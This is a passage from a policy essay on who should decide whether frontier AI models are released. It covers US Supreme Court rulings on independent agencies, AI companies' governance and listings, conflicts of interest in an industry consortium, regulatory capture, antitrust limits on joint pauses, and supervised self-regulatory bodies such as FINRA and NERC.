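Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating such agencies for about 140 years. Presidents still had considerable influence over the agencies because they appointed the commissioners, chose the chair and could dismiss anyone who performed badly. Removing the protection also undermines the other safeguards. A rule that reserves seats for the minority party achieves little if the president can empty them, and by the time of the ruling the FTC had only two members left. Sotomayor admitted that neither she nor the majority knew whether the new system would make government more responsive or more oppressive, and she thought that was a reason to leave the choice to Congress and the president.

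Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge cases, perhaps only because it thought they were independent, and the president now controls those powers. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but perhaps not several agencies acting together. A president would probably veto any law that took the powers back, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Gorsuch wants the courts to return these powers to Congress and the judiciary.

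### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The second case began in August 2025, when Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. A housing official had accused Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages. Trump demanded her resignation on social media, then announced her removal five days after the accusation. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

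The justices voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. They ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. He may try again to remove her if he provides both. But the majority also held that judges can review the president's reasons, and that those reasons must be substantial. The test is whether the official is unfit for the post or the president merely wants a "more congenial" replacement.

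The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the governors. Justice Clarence Thomas disputed this in a dissent, and Roberts answered him with the history of the early banks. Roberts wrote that the founders knew what could happen when people suspected politicians of manipulating money, so they kept the First Bank out of the president's control. In his view, the Federal Reserve belongs to the same tradition.

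Justice Amy Coney Barrett had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, but dissented here and said the two rulings were in "serious tension". She argued that if any agency that enforces a law against private parties must answer to the president, the Federal Reserve should too, because it regulates and can fine banks. She asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. She did not say that the governors' protection was unconstitutional. Her main complaint was that her colleagues had taken only a few paragraphs to settle a question neither side had raised.

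Sotomayor saw the same inconsistency but drew the opposite conclusion. She asked why monetary policy should be the only exception if the founders accepted that politicians should stay out of some decisions.

Barrett's objection is hard to answer on the majority's own terms because the historical comparison is loose. Private stockholders chose most or all of the early banks' directors, while the president appoints every governor of the Federal Reserve. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* concludes that the majority made a policy judgement that political control of monetary policy would do unacceptable damage. That judgement explains the two results better than the history does. It also means that the economic case for central bank independence strongly influenced the outcome of a dispute that was formally about the Constitution.

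In the ruling, Roberts counted the regional banks' private owners among the features that set the Federal Reserve apart, so an argument Hamilton made for a privately run bank now helps to protect a public board. Roberts warned that the Federal Reserve's exception might not cover new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy, and a consortium therefore could not easily claim it. A consortium would also have difficulty finding a similar example for AI from the founding era, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that future exceptions may depend on one.

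*Slaughter* does not forbid a consortium, because companies that withhold their own models are not using the president's power. Roberts noted that Congress has chartered bodies with no government power, such as the Boy Scouts. But his accountability argument applies more strongly to a consortium than to the FTC, because voters had elected the president who appointed Slaughter and the senators who confirmed her, while no elected official would have a say over the consortium's members.

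### An exception in America, common in Europe

The ruling on the FTC concerned one agency, but dozens of others have similar protections against dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), these now appear legally vulnerable, including those for the bodies that oversee labour relations and energy markets. In American law, the independent expert agency is now an exception that needs a special historical justification. If Congress created an agency with power to block AI releases, the president could probably dismiss its leaders for blocking a favoured company's model.

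Congress still has other ways to limit a president's control. It can require an agency to explain its decisions, consult the public, and have a quorum or more than a bare majority to act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to approve a model, and no party could hold more than three seats, the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. The president could dismiss the opposing members, but the commission would then have too few votes to approve any model.

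Whether that would protect the public depends on whether companies need the commission's approval before they release a model, as drug makers have needed the FDA's since 1962. If they do, they will press the president to fill the commission's empty seats. Otherwise, they can release any model while the commission is unable to act.

European judges have answered the accountability argument differently. German states supervised the authorities that checked how private firms handled personal data, and Germany argued that democracy requires officials to answer to a government that answers to parliament. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2010, holding that democracy allows public authorities outside the ordinary government hierarchy if they obey the law and the courts can review them. It added that parliament can appoint their leaders and require reports from them. In 2021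 the court ruled that Germany had left its energy regulator too little independence from the government.

These conditions are close to Majone's, so the European model remains a precedent for independent regulation by public bodies. It does not yet extend to frontier AI, because the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for the most capable models, is part of the European Commission.

The American ruling weakens a common argument for a consortium. An American developer can no longer say that it only wants the independence that expert agencies already have, because most of those agencies have probably lost it. But the ruling interprets one country's constitution, and it doesn't refute the theory that delegation can be legitimate.

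### Who controls the AI companies

A consortium's members would vote as their own directors and owners allowed, so the companies' internal structures matter. Directors of an ordinary American corporation must serve the company and its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, who had tried to protect its community-minded culture from a minority stockholder, eBay. Directors could still withhold a profitable model, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions and a board can reasonably argue that a disaster would also hurt stockholders. That argument is weaker when the harm would fall on other people and nobody could trace it to the company.

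A public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, states that its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

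This duty is hard for outsiders to enforce. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A town whose water system was attacked with a company's model could not sue on this basis. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the public benefit corporation form lets directors weigh the public interest, for instance when deciding whether to deploy a system, but does not make them directly accountable to the other people affected. A company can also give up its public benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the designation in 2024.

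Anthropic set up its trust to fill this gap. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which five trustees would at first elect one of the company's five directors, and eventually three. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of stock that now lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced before its listing.

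The trust's trustees resemble Rasmusen's, who act for beneficiaries under rules that someone else wrote. But the company's founders set up the trust, and under the 2023 design the trustees choose their own successors, whereas Federal Reserve governors need the consent of elected politicians to take office.

The trust shares control of Anthropic with the company's seven co-founders, who together hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. So for now the trust can check the founders, but not if the employees side with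 them.

Under the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the business, which is also a public benefit corporation. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, both elected officials, negotiated these terms because they supervise charities, and they can go to court if the foundation abandons its purpose. This gives voters an indirect influence over OpenAI that they lack over its competitors. But an attorney general can only enforce a charity's purpose and the promises it has made, and neither sets a public standard for releasing AI models.

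A board's formal powers may achieve little if the company's staff oppose how it uses them. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff, without whom the company could not function, wanted him back and threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within days Altman had returned and most of the directors were leaving.

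### Going public

AI companies have begun to sell shares on the stock market. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

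New stockholders will not control Anthropic's board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. Someone who bought every share of that class would still have less than half the votes on general matters and no say over the directors the trust elects.

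Investors can still put pressure on the company through the share price. If delaying a model makes the price fall, employees who own shares lose money, and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. This pressure need not favour haste, since a serious accident would also lower the price, but the next quarter's results will show the revenue lost to a delay and not any accident it prevented.

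A listing also brings public disclosure duties that a private company can avoid. Anthropic must now publish audited accounts and disclose important risks, and investors can sue it for misleading them about safety. These disclosures are useful to the public, but they are designed for investors. A company has to disclose a danger based on whether it matters to the value of the shares, not whether it matters to the people exposed to it.

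### Copying an independent agency inside a company

Some of the safeguards that protected agencies from presidents could protect safety staff from chief executives. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) uses OpenAI as its example. One team there tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a safety advisory group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members, so the board relied on his appointees to tell it about problems, even though it was supposed to be a check on him.

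Caputo proposed requiring the board to ratify appointments to the safety groups, protecting their members from dismissal, and funding the groups from a source that does not depend on the company's growth. The last proposal copies the Federal Reserve, which funds itself and needs no annual budget from Congress.

The accountability argument in *Slaughter*, that an independent commissioner obstructs an elected president, has much less force when an independent safety officer obstructs a company executive, whom the public did not elect. Caputo similarly argues that a government is at least meant to serve everyone, while profit and the public good can conflict in an AI company, so there is more reason to insulate the people there who look after the public good. The Constitution also allows a company to promise its safety officers the protection from removal that Congress can no longer give an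 FTC commissioner.

Keeping that promise is harder. Cook could ask a judge to keep her in office while she challenged her dismissal, but American courts usually award money to dismissed company employees rather than force the company to keep employing them. A company might dismiss a safety officer who blocked a release, release the model, and pay her a large settlement two years later. The board could also abolish the protection, unless the company's founding documents required someone else's consent, which at Anthropic could be the trust's.

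Separate funding is the easiest part to copy. A safety group of 100 people, at $1 million per person per year, would need $100 million a year. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would have to be $2.5 billion, or about 3% of what Anthropic raised in November. The group would still need the company's computers and unreleased models for testing, and an executive could delay that access even without control over the group's budget.

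Caputo accepts that insulated teams would cause friction and that outside regulation would still be necessary. His proposal is most useful for getting bad news to the board. A director who hears directly from the testers that a model is dangerous cannot later claim ignorance, and in a consortium that director's company would have to vote with the warning on record.

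## Commercial interest in the decision

A director who has heard such a warning still has a reason to vote for release, because the company earns its money by releasing models. This commercial interest is a separate problem from private ownership. Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that certifies electrical goods, began in the 1890s with money from fire insurers. It was private, but the insurers lost money whenever a faulty product burned down a building, so they wanted strict tests. The Minerals Management Service belonged to the US government, but it regulated the safety of offshore oil drilling while collecting billions of dollars a year in royalties from the same industry. The government split up the agency in 2010, after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers.

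### When a harmful release pays

Suppose a release would earn its developer $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The developer's expected cost is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it expects to gain and releases the model. Society's expected cost is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion. The release makes society worse off unless users gain at least $4 billion on top of the developer's profit.

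The developer in this example has judged the risk correctly, but it releases because other people would bear most of the harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. The developer would accept any risk below 2%, because at 2% its expected loss (0.02 × $50 billion) equals its profit. If users also gained $1 billion, society should accept a risk of no more than 0.4%. If the risk is between 0.4% and 2%, better testing won't change the developer's decision.

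Real developers have motives besides profit. Their leaders may fear causing a disaster, and OpenAI presumably gave up revenue when it halted a rollout in September. But people want a gatekeeper mainly for cases where such motives are too weak.

### Voting on a rival's model

In a consortium, the other members also vote, and they don't receive the $1 billion. Suppose $400 million of it comes from customers who leave the other five members, $80 million from each. A rival that votes only on its own finances will vote against the release, even if the model is safe. If all five vote this way and a release needs four votes out of six, the model won't be released.

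The members can escape this by trading approvals. Suppose each of the six has a model like the one in the example. If they approve all six, each company earns $1 billion from its own model, loses $400 million to the other five and faces $500 million in expected liability, which leaves it $100 million better off than if they had blocked them all. So they approve all six, although the releases carry a total of $30 billion in expected harm, of which the companies would pay only $3 billion.

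Whether members trade approvals or block each other's releases probably depends on how evenly matched the companies are. Members with similar models can trade approvals. If one company is far ahead, its rivals have little to gain from a trade and much to lose from the release, so they are more likely to block it. A small member with nothing close to release is in the weakest position, because it currently has no leverage over the others but will need their votes later.

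Commercial interest can affect a release decision without anyone lying about the evidence. If tests show a risk between 0.5% and 3%, an engineer can honestly defend either releasing the model or withholding it, and her employer's interest may influence which position she finds convincing.

### How an industry comes to control its regulator

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, above all to keep out competitors. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. He also studied state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many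 of them and where railways carried freight over long distances, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

Companies often have a stronger motive than consumers to influence a rule because each company has more money at stake. A rule that transfers $600 million from 300 million consumers to six companies costs each consumer $2 and gives each company $100 million, so the companies will hire lobbyists while hardly any consumer will read the rule.

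The theory does not explain some later events well. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although most established firms in both industries objected. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed to laws on car safety and clean air, which imposed large costs on a few companies for the benefit of millions of people. He thought such laws pass when a scandal or a determined campaigner gets the public's attention, as the thalidomide scandal did before the drug law of 1962.

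In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that people often infer capture from the mere fact that an industry benefits. They wanted evidence that a policy departs from the public interest and that the industry's own efforts caused the departure. They also described corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of using it against newcomers. The White House review of AI models could be an example, since The Next Web reported that officials had cut a mandatory 90-day review to a voluntary 30-day one. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, though, someone would still have to show that lobbying was the reason.

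A consortium's members would control the body that decides on releases from its first day, so they would not need to capture it. Majone's independent agency, by contrast, starts out separate from the companies it regulates, and legislators have tried to keep it separate by restricting what officials own. The Federal Reserve Act bars the Federal Reserve's governors from holding shares in banks. In 2021 two presidents of regional Federal Reserve Banks left after their personal trading became public, and the Federal Reserve then barred its senior officials from buying individual shares. FDA reviewers may not own shares in drug companies, and federal criminal law forbids officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances.

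An AI company's staff could hardly comply with the shareholding bans that apply to officials at central banks and drug regulators. An engineer with $5 million in company shares gains $100,000 if a release raises the share price by 2%. She may well ignore this, but outsiders cannot check. The bans exist so that the public doesn't have to trust an official's self-control.

### Who pays the examiner

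The FDA depends heavily on money from the companies it regulates. Congress has let it charge fees for reviewing drugs since 1992, and in recent years industry fees have supplied nearly half of its budget of about $7 billion and roughly two-thirds of the money for its work on human drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year.

The fees made reviews faster. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, it found, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees began to 3.5% in the eight years after. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put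 the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years of life, even on pessimistic assumptions.

The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees came with deadlines for reviewers. In 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Their first analysis put the odds of a safety withdrawal at 5.5 times those of other drugs, though this figure was very uncertain because so few drugs were withdrawn. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter found a similar pattern in a larger study in 2012.

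The fees that companies pay the FDA probably affect its deadlines more than its decisions. A company pays for the review whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and Congress fixes the total the fees should raise, so extra approvals do not enlarge the agency's budget. But the fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. Companies can therefore bargain regularly for faster reviews, and patients' groups have less influence over the outcome.

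Credit rating agencies had a much worse conflict of interest. These private firms grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the early 1970s bond issuers have paid for the grades. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Moody's revenue from rating complex securities rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them.

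Those downgrades alone don't prove that the fees were to blame, because almost everyone misjudged American house prices. A change in the 1970s gives better evidence. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two firms' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged them too.

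The FDA and the rating agencies both take the industry's money, but a company refused by the FDA cannot get American approval anywhere else. A bank that disliked Moody's rating could go to a competitor, so a strict agency risked losing the customer. AI evaluators are in the rating agencies' position if a developer can choose, pay and replace them. The White House accord leaves this open. It requires outside assessments without defining who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm might even assess controls it had helped to design. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

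### When rivals agree to delay a product

A consortium's rule that members wait for each other's approval may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that a court will not consider the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements to limit output are the standard example of these, and that a joint pause has the same form.

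Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to hold back a product. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big car makers of agreeing, from as early as 1953, to hold back equipment that would reduce smog. They settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the delayed technology would have protected the public, and engineers from rival companies had met to discuss technical standards, as engineers in an AI consortium would.

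The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until the danger is resolved. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still works like a joint restraint. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest, and a binding vote on releases belongs in that category.

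A consortium could make its members' promises believable through notices, inspections and forfeited deposits, but these would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

Its members would have several possible defences, none of them secure. They could argue for the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court applied to college football broadcasts in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) because a sports league cannot exist without some cooperation. The NCAA, which had restricted the broadcasts, still lost, and AI models can exist without a league. Safety has been a doubtful justification since the engineers' case of 1978, though Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause when outsiders would suffer most of the harm. Federal law reduces the penalties for registered research ventures and standards organisations, but it gives much less protection to companies that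 agree not to sell something. The members may lobby together for a law that requires a pause, and complying with such a law would not be a conspiracy.

Companies may avoid even cooperation that a court would allow, because a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the risk of scrutiny alone could deter useful joint testing. In September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that a new suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

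Deciding who gets early access can raise similar problems. Singh warns that Project Glasswing might count as a group boycott, since Google could use Mythos to secure its browser before competing browser makers could, and the security company CrowdStrike had an advantage over smaller firms. Singh recommends asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. It issued several quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter makes an antitrust case less likely but doesn't rule one out.

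### Proposals for an exemption

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would let AI developers share information about threats and coordinate defensive measures. The bill covers theft of models by foreign adversaries, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over an AI system, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). It would not protect price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market. Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill.

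A House amendment by Representative Bob Latta shows how narrow such an exemption can be. Under the text from the House Rules Committee (2026), a company claiming the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for the permitted purpose. Members that shared a newly discovered jailbreak could probably prove this. Members that had voted down a competitor's model would find it much harder, because the vote would also have protected their own sales.

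Amodei called in September for permission to coordinate a slower pace, and AI developers approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most competition lawyers oppose a special exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a politically mixed group of experts, and the most common answer was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation if the agencies explain how they will apply it. One expert said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that competition agencies have no expertise in weighing safety against competition, and that the engineers' case may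 forbid them to try. That objection seems right to me as a matter of institutional design, and it suggests that any permission for a joint delay should come from a body with a public mandate for safety.

### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, says that the real strategy of Anthropic's Dario Amodei is "regulatory capture". According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Sacks also predicted long queues for approval and a handicap in competing with China. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, expressed a similar personal opinion in September. He said that everyone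 should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Amodei replied in August, in a post that The Code archived, that it depends on what the regulation contains. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic also wants stricter tests for the most capable models, and its preferred way of slowing down would restrain only the leaders while others caught up.

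The exemption deals with the cost of compliance fairly well, because smaller companies would pay nothing. Without it, testing that cost $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but only about 0.03% from one earning $65 billion, as Anthropic was on course to do in August. Slowing only the leaders would also narrow their advantage, whereas Stigler's theory predicts that they would ask for rules that widen it. But a challenger that caught up would face the same restrictions just as it became a serious competitor, and their effect on it would depend largely on who had written the tests.

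Established companies can benefit even from an honest regulator. Carpenter showed in a 2004 model of drug approval that an agency that cares only about its reputation for safety may still favour older firms, because it knows their record. So an advantage for Anthropic or Google would not prove that either had captured the regulator. The charge of capture is more serious against a consortium, whose members would write the tests, judge newcomers and decide on any exemptions.

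Sacks would rely on liability instead of prior approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". He added that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. That advice is legally safe only if each company decides alone, since Section 1 may forbid rivals from agreeing not to build something.

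### Which remedy removes which bias

No single safeguard deals with all of these conflicts, and some make another one worse.

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of outsiders with no stake | Blocking rivals and trading approvals | Reliance on the companies for information and later jobs |
| Recusal of the company that made the model | Voting for one's own product | Rivals' interest in blocking it |
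| A levy that does not depend on decisions | An evaluator's fear of losing income | Members' own interests when they vote |
| Auditors chosen by lot | Shopping for a lenient verdict | Pressure on what the auditor may examine |
| Liability backed by insurance | Ignoring harm to other people | Blocking rivals, and harm too large to insure |

An independent majority helps only if the voting rule lets it decide. On a board of six company representatives and seven outsiders, the outsiders can approve a safe model that every company opposes if seven votes are enough. But if approval takes nine votes, any five companies can block a competitor's model. The outsiders may also change over time. Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, where conflicts of interest among the public representatives could lead the board away from public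 priorities. Long terms and a ban on working for the companies afterwards would reduce that danger but also shrink the pool of candidates.

Recusal works well when the conflicted person is one of many. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied nearly 1,400 members of FDA advisory committees and found that those with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to support it. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias. In a consortium of six developers, however, recusing the one whose model is under review leaves the decision to its five competitors. Recusing everyone with a commercial interest would leave nobody to decide, so recusal is useful only on a board that has enough outsiders.

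A levy can copy the better part of the FDA's funding system. Each company would pay a share based on its revenue, fixed for several years, regardless of what the evaluators concluded. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar industry money from the process of defining what counts as safe, though companies would still pay for shared testing equipment. They would also tie funding to access in the same agreement, so that a company could not keep paying while quietly denying evaluators access to its unreleased models.

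The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants. For half of them, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the random assignment contributed. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to issuers, but the final law replaced this with a study, and regulators never adopted the plan. AI has few qualified evaluators, so there might be only three or four to choose from at random.

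Liability is the only remedy in the table that changes the developer's own calculation. In the example with a 1% risk, the developer stops wanting to release once it would have to pay more than $100 billion for a disaster, twice what it can afford. The law could require it to buy insurance for the difference or prove that someone else will pay. From December 9, 2026, the EU will treat software as a product under strict liability, so victims won't have to prove negligence. But the new rules mainly compensate individuals, so a hospital whose own systems failed would need another legal basis for its claim. Someone would also still have to trace the attack to a particular model.

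Members of a consortium could also guarantee each other's liabilities, as American nuclear operators do in part through a shared fund of about $16 billion. If each of the six had to pay up to $50 billion for a disaster caused by any member's model, approving all six models would cost each company about $3 billion in expected liability instead of $0.5 billion. Trading approvals would no longer be profitable. The companies would still have an interest in blocking a competitor's safe model, so outsiders would need to make the decision. Together the six could pay only $300 billion of the $500 billion, so people who have no vote would still bear part of the risk.

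## Industry bodies supervised by government

People who have no vote in an industry body still get some protection if a public agency has final authority over its decisions. The United States has used this arrangement for decades through self-regulatory organizations (SROs), private bodies that write and enforce binding rules for their industry under the supervision of a government agency. The best known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the firms that sell securities to the public. Several proposals from 2026 would set up an AI regulator in the same way.

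### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. With few exceptions, firms that sell securities to the public must belong to FINRA. A broker that resigned would have to give up most of its business, whereas state-chartered banks could once escape the Federal Reserve's rule on reserves by resigning their membership. Members fund FINRA through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading.

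FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. The board can't make rules on its own. FINRA sends each proposed rule to the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment and approves it only if it is consistent with securities law. The SEC has 45 days to act, but can take up to 240 over a contested rule. It can also delete or rewrite FINRA's existing rules.

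If a broker disputes a finding by FINRA's examiners, for example that it overcharged customers, a FINRA hearing officer and usually two people from the industry hear the case. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. A developer refused by a consortium would have no equivalent of the appeals to the SEC and the court.

Government supervision also helps protect industry bodies from antitrust claims. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer who was not a member, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court let him sue under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's treatment of him. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions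 because the SEC had power over them. A law that had an agency supervise an AI industry body could give the body's members antitrust protection that an unsupervised consortium lacks.

### From voluntary rules to binding ones

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the electricity grid, began as something close to a consortium. American utilities set it up as a council after a blackout in 1965, and it wrote standards that its members followed voluntarily. In August 2003 a failure in Ohio spread and cut power to about 50 million people. Investigators found that the companies involved had broken several of the standards. In 2005 Congress made the standards binding, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and put NERC under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

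NERC's trustees must be independent of the industry, which makes its board more independent than FINRA's. But FERC is a weaker supervisor than the SEC. It can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself. The long delay before cold-weather standards became binding shows the risk. After a freeze in 2011 shut down power plants in Texas, federal and NERC staff recommended better preparation, and NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. Another freeze in February 2021 cut power to millions of Texans, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the first binding cold-weather standards that August. Failures in the gas supply also contributed, so it is unclear how much an earlier standard would have helped.

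The newest case is horse racing. In 2020, Congress passed a law that put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of drug testing and track safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By the Authority's own count, horse deaths at the tracks it oversees fell from 1.23 per 1,000 starts in 2023 to 0.90 in 2024, but deaths had already been falling for a decade before the law took effect.

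| Body | Supervisor | Board | Can the supervisor rewrite its rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | SEC | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Yes |
| NERC | FERC | Independent trustees and the chief executive | No |
| Horseracing Authority | FTC | 5 independent and 4 industry directors | Yes, since late 2022 |

### FINRA's record

The best-documented failure occurred at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed its dealers. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as 20⅛. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at 20¼ and sold them at 20 lost $250, twice the loss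 from a gap of one eighth.

The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to enforce its own rules against the dealers. The association had to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board and separate its regulators from the market they policed. FINRA's public majority comes from that settlement. Supervision did eventually work, but only after two academics noticed the dealers' conduct, which neither the association nor the SEC had stopped.

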